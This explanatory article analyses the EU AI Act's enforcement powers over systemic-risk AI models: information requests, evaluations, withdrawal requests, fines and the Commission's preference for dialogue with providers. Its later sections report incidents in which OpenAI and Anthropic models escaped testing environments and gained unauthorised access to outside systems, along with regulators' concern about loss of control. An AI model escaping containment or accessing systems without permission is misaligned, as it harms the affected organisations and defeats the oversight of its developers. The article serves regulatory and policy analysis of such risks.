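# How European Commission and AI Office leaders describe enforcing the rules on systemic-risk AI models

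## The enforcement powers and the officials who speak about them

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a regulation of June 2024 that sets rules for companies that develop, sell or use AI in the European Union. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. National authorities enforce most of the Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and delegates the work to a department called the AI Office, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explained before the Act came into force. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the companies behind these models, test the models, ask for changes or for a model's removal from the EU market, and impose fines.

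Commission officials discussed these powers well before they could use them. They have mostly said that they would normally rely on cooperation, with compulsion as a backup and removal of a model as a last resort. The accuracy of that description depends partly on the law, which differs in places from the officials' summaries, and partly on who is speaking.

### Systemic-risk models and what their providers must do

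The heaviest duties fall on providers of systemic-risk models. A provider is the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, for payment or free of charge. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text on its website, defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and be able to spread at scale through products that depend on the model. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a notice of 3 August, gives as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

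The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes two ways a model can be classed as posing systemic risk. The usual way is by using more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in training. The law then presumes that the model belongs in the class, though its provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it.

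The provider then has four duties, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that hosts an annotated copy of the Act, reproduces in full in *Article 55*.

- It must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods and document the results. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
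- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures. A serious incident is one that leads to, for example, a death, serious damage to property or the environment, or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- It must give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattack.

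These duties add to the lighter ones that Articles 53 and 54 place on providers of general-purpose models, such as technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content and, for companies outside the EU, an authorised representative. A provider can show that it meets its Article 55 duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

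The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and the enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, so for a year providers had obligations that the Commission could not enforce. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 package of amendments that postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems, did not change the August 2026 date for model providers. The firm also says that models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Officials therefore have much stronger legal backing when they warn a company about a newly released model than when they warn it about a model from 2024.

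### Information and evaluation

The mildest power is the request for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation it already had to draw up, or for any additional information needed to assess its compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider may answer through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they send. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office first used this power on 24 August 2026.

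Evaluating a model is more intrusive than requesting information about it under Article 91. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office may do this only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level. A risk investigation typically follows an alert from the Scientific Panel, the 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement, though the wording does not require one. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing and may request access to the model through its programming interface or by other means, including source code.

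The extent of that access became clear only in July 2026, with the procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission may ask for the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves), access to the servers that host it, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may ask for everything that the provider's own employees can access. It may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the company cannot monitor the evaluation.

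### Article 93: the power to request measures

The power behind every statement about taking a model off the market is in the European Commission's *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to do any of the following:

- (a) take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- (b) implement mitigation measures, where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" that the model poses a systemic risk across the EU;
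- (c) restrict the model's "making available on the market", withdraw it or recall it.

Oddly, the text sets a stricter condition for mitigation than for the harsher remedies of restriction, withdrawal and recall. Before the Commission can ask a company to add a safeguard under point (b), the AI Office must have evaluated the model, and the evaluation must have raised that concern. The harsher remedies have no condition of their own beyond the opening words, so, read literally, the text would let the Commission ask a company to pull a model without evaluating it first. The Commission would still have to show that removal was necessary and appropriate, which it might struggle to do in court without an evaluation.

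Point (a) covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the four duties specific to systemic-risk models. So if a provider fails to report a serious incident, the Commission cannot use point (a) to request that it comply. It can instead evaluate the model and then request mitigation, go straight to point (c), or fine the provider for the breach itself.

Under Article 93 the Commission may "request" measures, but the article gives it no power to order them or carry them out. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier described the power more strongly at the daily press briefing on 11 September 2026. "In extreme cases and where necessary", he told reporters, "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) took this wording from the news agency AFP. Article 93 does not limit the measures to extreme cases, and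 the provider would be the one to withdraw the model. However, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses, which narrows the difference between Regnier's description and the article.

It is also unclear what withdrawing or recalling a model would involve. Article 3 defines "making available on the market" for both AI systems and general-purpose models, so the meaning of a restriction is fairly settled. Its definitions of withdrawal and recall cover only AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, not the model inside. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, which shows the text after the amendments of July 2026, has the same wording, so legislators did not extend the definitions then. The natural solution is to apply these definitions to models. Withdrawal would then mean stopping further supply of the model, and recall would mean getting it back, taking it out of service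 or disabling it where customers already use it. This reading is sensible but relies on an analogy, and a provider facing a recall request could dispute how far its duty extends into products that other companies have built.

The power in EU law closest to the spokesperson's "we can restrict" is in the July 2026 procedural rules, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* dates as in force from 10 August. Before opening proceedings for a fine, the Commission may order interim measures by decision, including keeping a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that on first examination the provider appears to have broken the Act.

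Its legal basis looks weaker than that of Article 93, however. The Commission adopted these rules under two provisions of the Act that authorise it to set out detailed arrangements for evaluations, and arrangements and safeguards for fining proceedings. Neither provision mentions interim measures. A provider that received such an order would have an obvious argument that the Commission had given itself a power the legislators never granted. The EU's Court of Justice would have to settle the point.

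### Structured dialogue

Under Articles 91, 92 and 93, the AI Office "may" open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before the Commission makes its request. Providers have no right to this dialogue under these articles, and the Commission can skip it. It is distinct from the technical compliance dialogues, the informal exchanges that the AI Office has held with providers since 2025. The European Commission's FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the formal powers as being for cases where those informal exchanges are not sufficient. Trying informal exchanges first is the Commission's policy, which it could change without a change in the law.

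Under Article 93, if the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by offering remedies, without a formal finding that they broke the rules. The dialogue is also useful to the Commission because a provider can volunteer mitigation that the Commission could not request under point (b) without an evaluation. If the provider later breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen any fining proceedings that it had closed.

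### Fines

Everything above rests on the fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that, intentionally or negligently, infringes the relevant provisions of the Act, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. The same ceiling applies in every case:

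maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Above that, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, so a provider with €20 billion in turnover risks up to €600 million. For smaller providers the maximum is €15 million, which is 15% of a year's sales for a start-up with €100 million in turnover. Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1% or €7.5 million, for failures over information and access, but the official text has no such tier, so a company that withholds information or access from the AI Office risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks its substantive duties. Christoph puts the maximum at 6% of turnover under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and at 4% under the EU's data protection regulation.

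Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the conduct, or from the end of continuing conduct, to impose the fine. A request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years plus any time in court. When setting the amount, the Commission must take account of the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the provider has made, including those under a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. *Recital 169*, an explanatory note to the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, confirms that the Court can also review every other Commission decision under the Act.

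The Commission seems to lack the power to impose periodic penalty payments, which in other fields of EU law build up day by day until a company complies. Article 101 mentions them in passing, in the sentence on how to set amounts, but only grants the power to impose fines. A rich provider determined to keep a model on the market could, in principle, pay the maximum fine and continue to offer the model.

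### Who speaks, and with what authority

The AI Office is legally part of the Commission, and under Article 3 of the Act any reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission. Officials and journalists often say that "the AI Office" will investigate, fine or ban, but the Commission makes the formal decisions, such as imposing a fine or issuing an interim order. The Office gathers information, talks to providers and runs evaluations. On its website, the Commission similarly describes the Office as enforcing the model rules with powers that the Act gives to the Commission. The Office's director can therefore say with authority what the staff are doing and what they think of a provider, but cannot promise a fine or the withdrawal of a model.

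Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, was the Act's most prominent political advocate while the EU negotiated it. He left office in September 2024, eleven months before providers of general-purpose models had any duties under the Act and almost two years before the Commission could enforce them. His statements are therefore evidence of what the Commission wanted from the law, but not of how it uses its enforcement powers.

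Political responsibility now lies with Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, who took office in December 2024. She answers to the European Parliament and sits in the College of Commissioners, which takes the Commission's decisions collectively. Of the people who speak publicly about these powers, she comes closest to deciding whether the Commission uses them. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* records that Virkkunen replied when the Polish MEP Piotr Müller asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models.

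Lucilla Sioli directs the AI Office. Sioli has been an EU official since 1997 and was the Commission's director for AI and digital industry when it announced the appointment on 29 May 2024, with effect from 16 June, according to Kroet, in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge*. *Lucilla SIOLI Bio*, from IHI, an EU health research partnership, and *Lucilla Sioli*, from AI Week, an Italian conference, both list Sioli as director of the AI Office. Neither biography is dated, so they are weak evidence that Sioli still holds the post in late 2026, but no announcement of a successor has surfaced.

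Two units below the director do most of the enforcement work. Staff in the Regulation and Compliance unit investigate infringements and administer sanctions, according to TechRepublic's *What is the EU’s AI Office?*. The AI Safety unit has had a head, Matthieu Delescluse, only since December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*).

As a spokesperson, Regnier makes no decisions but speaks for the Commission on the record. Statements from the press briefing are therefore a better guide to the Commission's agreed position than a director's remark at a conference, though they are less reliable on legal detail, as the September answer on withdrawing models showed. Reporters in Brussels also quote unnamed "Commission officials", often from background briefings where reporters must agree not to name the speakers. These officials may be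 the best informed of all, but readers cannot tell whether they work on enforcement or in the press service, and the Commission can disown their remarks the next day.

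## Cooperation first: what officials mean by it and why they prefer it

Officials use "cooperation" to mean that a provider informs the AI Office and adjusts its practices without a formal demand. The European Commission came closest to a definition in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), where it promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach". It encouraged providers to work informally with the Office while training a model, and said it expected providers of systemic-risk models to report proactively.

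Officials use "cooperation" to mean three things: signing the Code of Practice, taking part in technical compliance dialogues, and the leniency the Commission promised signatories for the first year.

### The Code, the dialogues and the year of leniency

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with contributions from more than 1,400 participants, including AI companies. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to systemic-risk models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer is on the list.

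For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. The Code is a convenient way to demonstrate compliance, but according to the Commission's guidelines, only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of conformity. Kroet's *Is Europe ready to police AI?* therefore goes too far in reporting that signatories "are deemed compliant". A signatory can leave the Code at any time. Companies outside the Code must explain their own measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

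Much less is public about the technical compliance dialogues. In its FAQ on the enforcement powers, the European Commission says they cover how providers assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it names no company and gives no example of a practice that changed because of them. Companies do not have to sign the Code to take part, since the Commission invited any provider that expected difficulties to contact the Office. Unlike the structured dialogue under Article 93, these talks do not lead to binding commitments.

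The European Commission has published two versions of its promise of leniency. Its questions and answers on the final Code say that if signatories do not implement everything at once, the AI Office will assume good faith and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". The more guarded version in its *General FAQ* says only that the Office "will not necessarily consider them to have broken their commitments under the code", and promises nothing about violations of the Act itself.

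The Commission gave up little under either version, because it could not fine anyone, signatory or not, before August 2026. In the guidelines, it also promised "particular consideration" to any company about to release its first systemic-risk model, whether or not the company had signed. The leniency might still affect whether companies are later fined for conduct during that first year, since the Commission has five years to impose a fine. However, it wrote that from 2 August 2026 it would fine providers "not fully compliant on that date", which suggests that it does not plan to pursue breaches that companies have fixed by then.

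### From Breton's "launchpad" to "nothing changes in August"

Thierry Breton's statements contain little about enforcement. On 8 December 2023, hours after negotiators reached a deal on the Act, he called it "much more than a rulebook" and presented it as a launchpad for European start-ups and researchers (Breton, 2023, *Statement by Commissioner Breton*). When the Commission set up the AI Office in May 2024, Daily Sabah quoted him as saying the office would foster an AI ecosystem "innovative, competitive and respectful of EU rules and values". Neither remark concerns what would happen to a provider that broke the rules, and no later statement by Breton on enforcement has been found.

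The idea of working with the companies came from another commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, then the executive vice-president for digital policy. She said in the Commission's announcement that the Office would evaluate and test models "together with developers and a scientific community" (reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*).

Lucilla Sioli has said more, though not always about cooperation with companies. *View of AI from the European Commission* (Sioli, 2024), a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, paired the Office's duty to enforce the model rules with its task of promoting innovation. The next talk was a webinar for the Institute of International and European Affairs (IIEA), an Irish think tank, which released the recording on 28 February 2025. The IIEA's summary, *Enforcing the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025),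 uses "coherent cooperation" to mean cooperation between regulators in different sectors and member states, so it is not evidence that Sioli was promising companies gentle treatment.

Sioli returned to ICML on 19 July 2025, the day after the Commission published its guidelines. In the abstract of *EU Policy for General Purpose AI under the AI Act*, Sioli presented the Code as guidance for companies. The other items in the abstract were preparations for supervising those companies: a tender "to build evaluation and enforcement capacity", a network of evaluators and the Scientific Panel. So while the Commission was seeking signatories that month, its AI director was also telling researchers about plans for enforcement.

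Sioli gave her fullest account in an interview with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, on 28 August 2025, transcribed in *Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025). The interviewer, Laura Caroli, asked whether the Commission would trust signatories more and give them more freedom in how they carried out the measures. Sioli replied that signing showed a willingness to comply and that there was "a certain trust that goes in both directions". She also gave a more practical reason, which was that the Code worked "like a checklist" and made it simpler for officials in Brussels to see whether a company was complying. Companies that chose another route would get more questions, she said, but this was not "anything particularly unfriendly".

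So the Office treats signatories better partly because a checklist saves it work, but the checklist protects the public only if someone verifies the answers. Sioli also said that at least three of the Office's six units work on AI policy and on funding research and innovation, and described innovation and trust as "two sides of the same coin". The department that would build a case against a model is therefore also responsible for getting Europeans to use AI, which may help explain why it prefers dialogue.

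Henna Virkkunen used similar language when the Commission presented the Code on 10 July 2025. She said signing would secure companies "a clear, collaborative route to compliance", in a statement quoted by Reuters (Chee, 2025, *EU Code of Practice to Help Form AI Rules*). She added that AI stakeholders had helped to design the Code and that it was "aligned with their needs", which was a good argument for signing but an awkward one for anyone who wanted the Code to be demanding.

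A year later her emphasis had shifted. Presenting a plan on cybersecurity and AI in July 2026, Virkkunen said that the AI Office was "already working with AI companies to implement these rules" and that it would have enforcement powers in less than a month (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). She also called testing models before release "key to reducing risk".

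The Commission's FAQ on the enforcement powers, written shortly before they took effect, is the clearest statement of the policy. It calls the technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because the Office would continue the dialogues and, "if anything", intensify them. The same answer lists the formal powers, up to recalling a model, as the fallback.

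### The argument for talking first

Officials' case for cooperation seems to rest on four premises. They have not set these out in one place, and they have stated some of them only in part.

**Providers hold the information.** The Commission is fairly open about this. Its reason for sending non-signatories more requests for information is that the Office will have "less of an understanding" of how they comply. Officials have not explained why informal talks should yield more than a formal demand. Presumably engineers speak more freely when a wrong answer cannot lead to a fine. But a regulator that depends on companies for information also has a good reason to compel them to provide it.

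**The science is unsettled.** The Commission said in its guidelines that it would take into account that outside evaluation was still developing and that evaluators' methods might be inconsistent. Sioli told CSIS that the AI Office and its counterparts abroad were testing models jointly to advance the science of evaluation. A year later, officials still had little experience to draw on and no scientific consensus on how to prevent large-scale harm, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*

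The lack of an agreed test for when a model is safe enough may explain why officials prefer dialogue, though this is an inference. Without such a test, the Commission might struggle to prove to a court that a company's safeguards fell short, but it can press for better ones in conversation without proving anything. The argument is strong for duties such as mitigating the risk of a cyberattack. It is weaker for simpler duties such as publishing a summary of training data, which no scientific dispute prevents a company from doing.

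**Dialogue improves practice sooner than formal proceedings do.** The Commission says that the dialogues are meant to improve how providers assess and mitigate risk, and that informal cooperation during training helps models reach the market on time. Officials don't state the comparison with formal proceedings. It is an inference, but there is some support for it. Developers release new generations of models every few months, whereas the Commission's early proceedings under the Digital Services Act produced no fines in the first year, as Christoph notes.

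Informal talks can also cover models still in development, over which the Commission's powers are less certain. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the Act generally exempts testing before release.

Christoph's account of the Digital Services Act also contains the best counterargument. Platforms that might have treated the law as a formality changed course once they saw the Commission requesting information and publishing preliminary findings. If so, formal steps can change behaviour long before anyone pays a fine, and the Commission does not always have to choose between quick dialogue and slow proceedings.

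The Commission states outright in its FAQ that formal powers back up the dialogue, but until August 2026 this was only a promise.

### How the large providers behaved

The main public evidence from that first year is a complaint by an unnamed AI Office official, which Bertuzzi (2026) reported on 24 March 2026 in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*. The official said that the Office wanted providers to be more proactive, and that some smaller companies had been forthcoming but larger ones had been hesitant to share information, including through the mandatory summary of their training data.

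That last detail most weakens the case for cooperation. If large companies held back even a document that the law requires them to publish, goodwill was not enough to get them to meet the legal minimum. But one anonymous remark is limited evidence. The official named no company, and some of the hesitation may have been lawful because older models have a longer deadline.

Companies and their lawyers describe the period more favourably. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the Office, wrote in December 2026 that supervision before August had been "very cooperative". Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for the region, told Bertuzzi at the start of enforcement that the company had "collaborated closely" with the Commission. Both have an interest in good relations with the regulator. Mätzler's remark is also compatible with the March complaint, because it is about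 how the Office treated companies, and the Office can be accommodating while the largest companies tell it little.

OpenAI has since said that it publishes training data summaries to comply with the Act, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (28 August 2026). That is progress on the document the official had complained about. Axios does not say when OpenAI began publishing them, so we cannot tell whether dialogue or the approach of fines led to the change.

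Critics of the cooperative approach would expect what the official described. A large company gains little by disclosing early if nobody can punish it for being late. Disclosure can also hurt it, because details of training data may help rivals or copyright holders with a claim. It can wait because it has lawyers who can produce everything at the deadline. A small company without a compliance department has more reason to come forward, because it gets more out of the regulator's free advice. Christoph warned in May 2026 that the Office could strain its credibility if it kept deferring to informal engagement after August, and that companies would draw their own conclusions from vague assurances. The German MEP Axel Voss has since complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like, as Uuk reported in October.

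According to the Commission's guidelines, officials had no choice but to rely on cooperation in the first year, though companies' duties already applied. The Commission also says that the Office used the time to build the structures and skills it needed for enforcement. In Mätzler's reading, the Office's first formal requests showed that it expected companies to have spent the year preparing their documents and either signing the Code or finding another way to comply.

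This is a fair defence of the year before August 2026, but it does not explain why dialogue should still come first now that the Commission has a choice. Officials' case for that rests on the threat of formal powers, which works best when companies know what will trigger it. The Commission's FAQ sets no deadline for a dialogue and no test for when one is "not sufficient", so a large provider that prefers to wait can still hope for another meeting instead of formal action.

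## Formal demands since August 2026 and the dispute over testing

The Commission made its first formal demands three weeks after its powers took effect. On 24 August 2026 it sent AI companies a letter titled "Simple request for information", as Mätzler recounts. Two days later Virkkunen described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, but did not name them.

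### What the Commission asked, and whom

By Virkkunen's account, the safety questions covered three subjects:

- security, meaning how providers protect their models and physical infrastructure so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- outside evaluation, meaning how much access providers give to external evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- monitoring, meaning how providers track the use of a model after its release.

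Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. An AI Office official had complained about the summaries in March. On copyright, the Commission therefore followed its stated policy of asking informally first and using its powers when the response was inadequate.

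Virkkunen said that not every provider had received the safety questions, because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some of them in recent months. A company could apparently avoid formal questions by talking to the Office. This rewards cooperation, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company that received no questions had good safeguards or had only talked to the Office.

Reuters, however, reported on 9 October that the Commission first asked more than 30 companies about safety and security, and only later about transparency and copyright (Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, 2026). Euractiv's version is more likely to be right because it comes from an interview in the week of the requests and fits Mätzler's statement that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. The Reuters report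 also mentions fines of up to 7% of turnover, but that ceiling applies to the Act's bans on certain uses of AI, not to its rules for model providers.

The word "simple" in the heading may matter because, in EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to a "simple request" but must adopt a formal decision before it can fine the company for not answering. Euractiv describes a similar process here, in which the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not answering. Article 101 makes no such distinction, so the Commission seems to be showing restraint by adding the extra step.

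### When OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests

Two incidents made the choice of recipients controversial. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Readers of Virkkunen's August interview could conclude that the Commission had left both companies out because it was already talking to them. Neither company immediately answered when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted it. According to Cornelißen, Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission was in close contact with both, which was consistent with that conclusion.

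On 9 October, Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) carried the news that afternoon, and Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) has a fuller version. The Commission had previously confirmed sending more than 30 requests but had not named any recipients.

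Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarizes Euronews as saying that the AI Office sent the requests because it judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

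The reports disagree on when the requests went out. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg article and dates them to October, which would mean the first nine days of the month, since Virkkunen had confirmed them by the 9th. But October may only be when the requests became public. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. That description very likely covers at least one of OpenAI and Anthropic.

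The date of the requests affects how we judge the policy of seeking cooperation first. If the two companies received them in August, they faced formal demands despite close dialogue. If the requests came later, the Office tried voluntary disclosure, found it insufficient and then made formal demands, which is the order its FAQ describes. The Commission has confirmed that it sent requests to both companies and that both have replied, but the explanation about insufficient documents rests on Euronews' reporting.

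### Virkkunen's claim that the existing law is enough

Virkkunen changed her public emphasis between August and October. On the day the first requests went out, she presented the Act as a safeguard against hostile actors who want to exploit AI (Borak, 2026, *EU seeks to get ahead of AI risks with regulation, Virkkunen says*). By October she was talking about models that act without anyone's permission.

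When asked in September about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Act was "fully enforced" and no longer just rules on paper. "Fully enforceable" would have been more accurate, since the Commission had publicly confirmed only one formal step by then, the round of requests.

According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI that improves itself. Constantin reports that Virkkunen said in her opening remarks that the security questions in the first requests included whether models run in environments they cannot escape. Euractiv's August account had mentioned theft of the model but not escape. Virkkunen may have been describing the same questions with a new emphasis,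 or a later set.

Virkkunen told the International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". She said the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules. She mentioned the requests but did not name the companies.

In the Reuters interview, Virkkunen responded to some technology companies that had called the Act outdated. She said legislators had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessments, the involvement of outside experts and continued monitoring, and that the law covered a model's whole lifecycle. Her point about new developments is persuasive, because a duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks does not go out of date when a new kind of risk appears, as a list of banned behaviours would. Lawyers disagree with her about the lifecycle, because both incidents happened during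 testing.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before they reach the market or enter service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act therefore "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. Scannell thinks the legislators never foresaw agents escaping during tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent enters service by escaping.

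An unnamed Commission official took the opposing view, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that if a model escapes and has an impact on the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The official considered the Hugging Face breach such a case. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny adds that the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

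The Act's text supports Scannell's position on the escape itself. Under Article 3, a company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and puts a system into service by supplying it for its intended purpose. A company whose agent escapes has not supplied it to anyone. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, so an unreleased model may fall outside the rules on that ground too.

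The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. Nobody planned the escapes as tests of that kind, so this exception does not seem to help the Commission.

The exemption also does not mention an impact on the EU market. That phrase resembles the definition of systemic risk, which covers the kind of harm providers must guard against, not when the Act starts to apply. The comparison with a virus is weak for a similar reason, because rules on dangerous viruses bind a laboratory from the start, while the Act exempts testing.

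The Commission has two better arguments. One concerns which model escaped. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider develops from the same large training run as a single model, with one lifecycle that begins when that run starts. If the escaped agent used a version of a model that EU customers could already buy, the Commission could argue that the model was already on the market and that the exemption had ended. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the argument at least starts from the wording of Article 2(8). It would depend on which model versions were available in the EU, which the Commission declined to say on 11 September, according to a report by the German technology site heise that Cornelißen cites.

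The other argument concerns the company's practices more than the escape. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and OpenAI and Anthropic both sell advanced models in the EU. The Commission could treat an escape as evidence that a provider's risk assessment or security is inadequate for those models too. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which seems close to this argument. A provider could answer that its safeguards for a product have little bearing on a laboratory test. Still, this reading gives Article 55's reference to development some meaning without cancelling the exemption.

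Virkkunen's statement that the Act covers the whole lifecycle therefore goes further than the unnamed official's, and probably further than the law. She also wants more testing, and told dpa that hard competition was creating a danger that companies would release products without testing them enough. Her two positions are in tension, because if more of a model's dangerous behaviour comes out in tests before release, more of it happens in the phase that the legislators exempted.

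Timing is also a problem, though the public dispute has mostly overlooked it. Inside IT covered OpenAI's admission on 22 July and Anthropic's on 31 July, so both incidents took place before the Commission could enforce the rules. To stay within its policy of fining providers that were not fully compliant on 2 August, the Commission would have to show that the weaknesses behind the escapes persisted until then.

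### Who told the Commission

The Hugging Face breach also tested the duty to report serious incidents. Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who helped to negotiate the Act, has complained that the EU learned of the breach from a company blog post. But by 26 August Euractiv had reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. The two accounts could both be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the public disclosure in July, but no date for the notification has surfaced.

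OpenAI's deadline for reporting is also uncertain. The Act sets no deadline in days. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to file an initial report after they learn that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. But a break-in at another company's systems does not obviously count as a serious incident under the Act, unless it leads to one of the harms in its definition.

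OpenAI's notification also has some bearing on the dispute over testing. If the Act did not apply to the test, OpenAI had no duty to report the incident. By notifying the EU under the Act, it acted as if it had that duty. This does not bind OpenAI in court, since a careful company may report an incident without conceding that it must, but it makes the exemption a little more awkward to invoke later.

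The Commission cannot count on every provider to do the same. Experts on the Scientific Panel warned Virkkunen at a meeting that leading laboratories were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report. The AI Office can also learn of problems through a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models, according to Mätzler. An employee is the most likely person to report an escape that stayed inside a laboratory's own network, because no customer would notice it.

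### The questions of November and the prospect of formal proceedings

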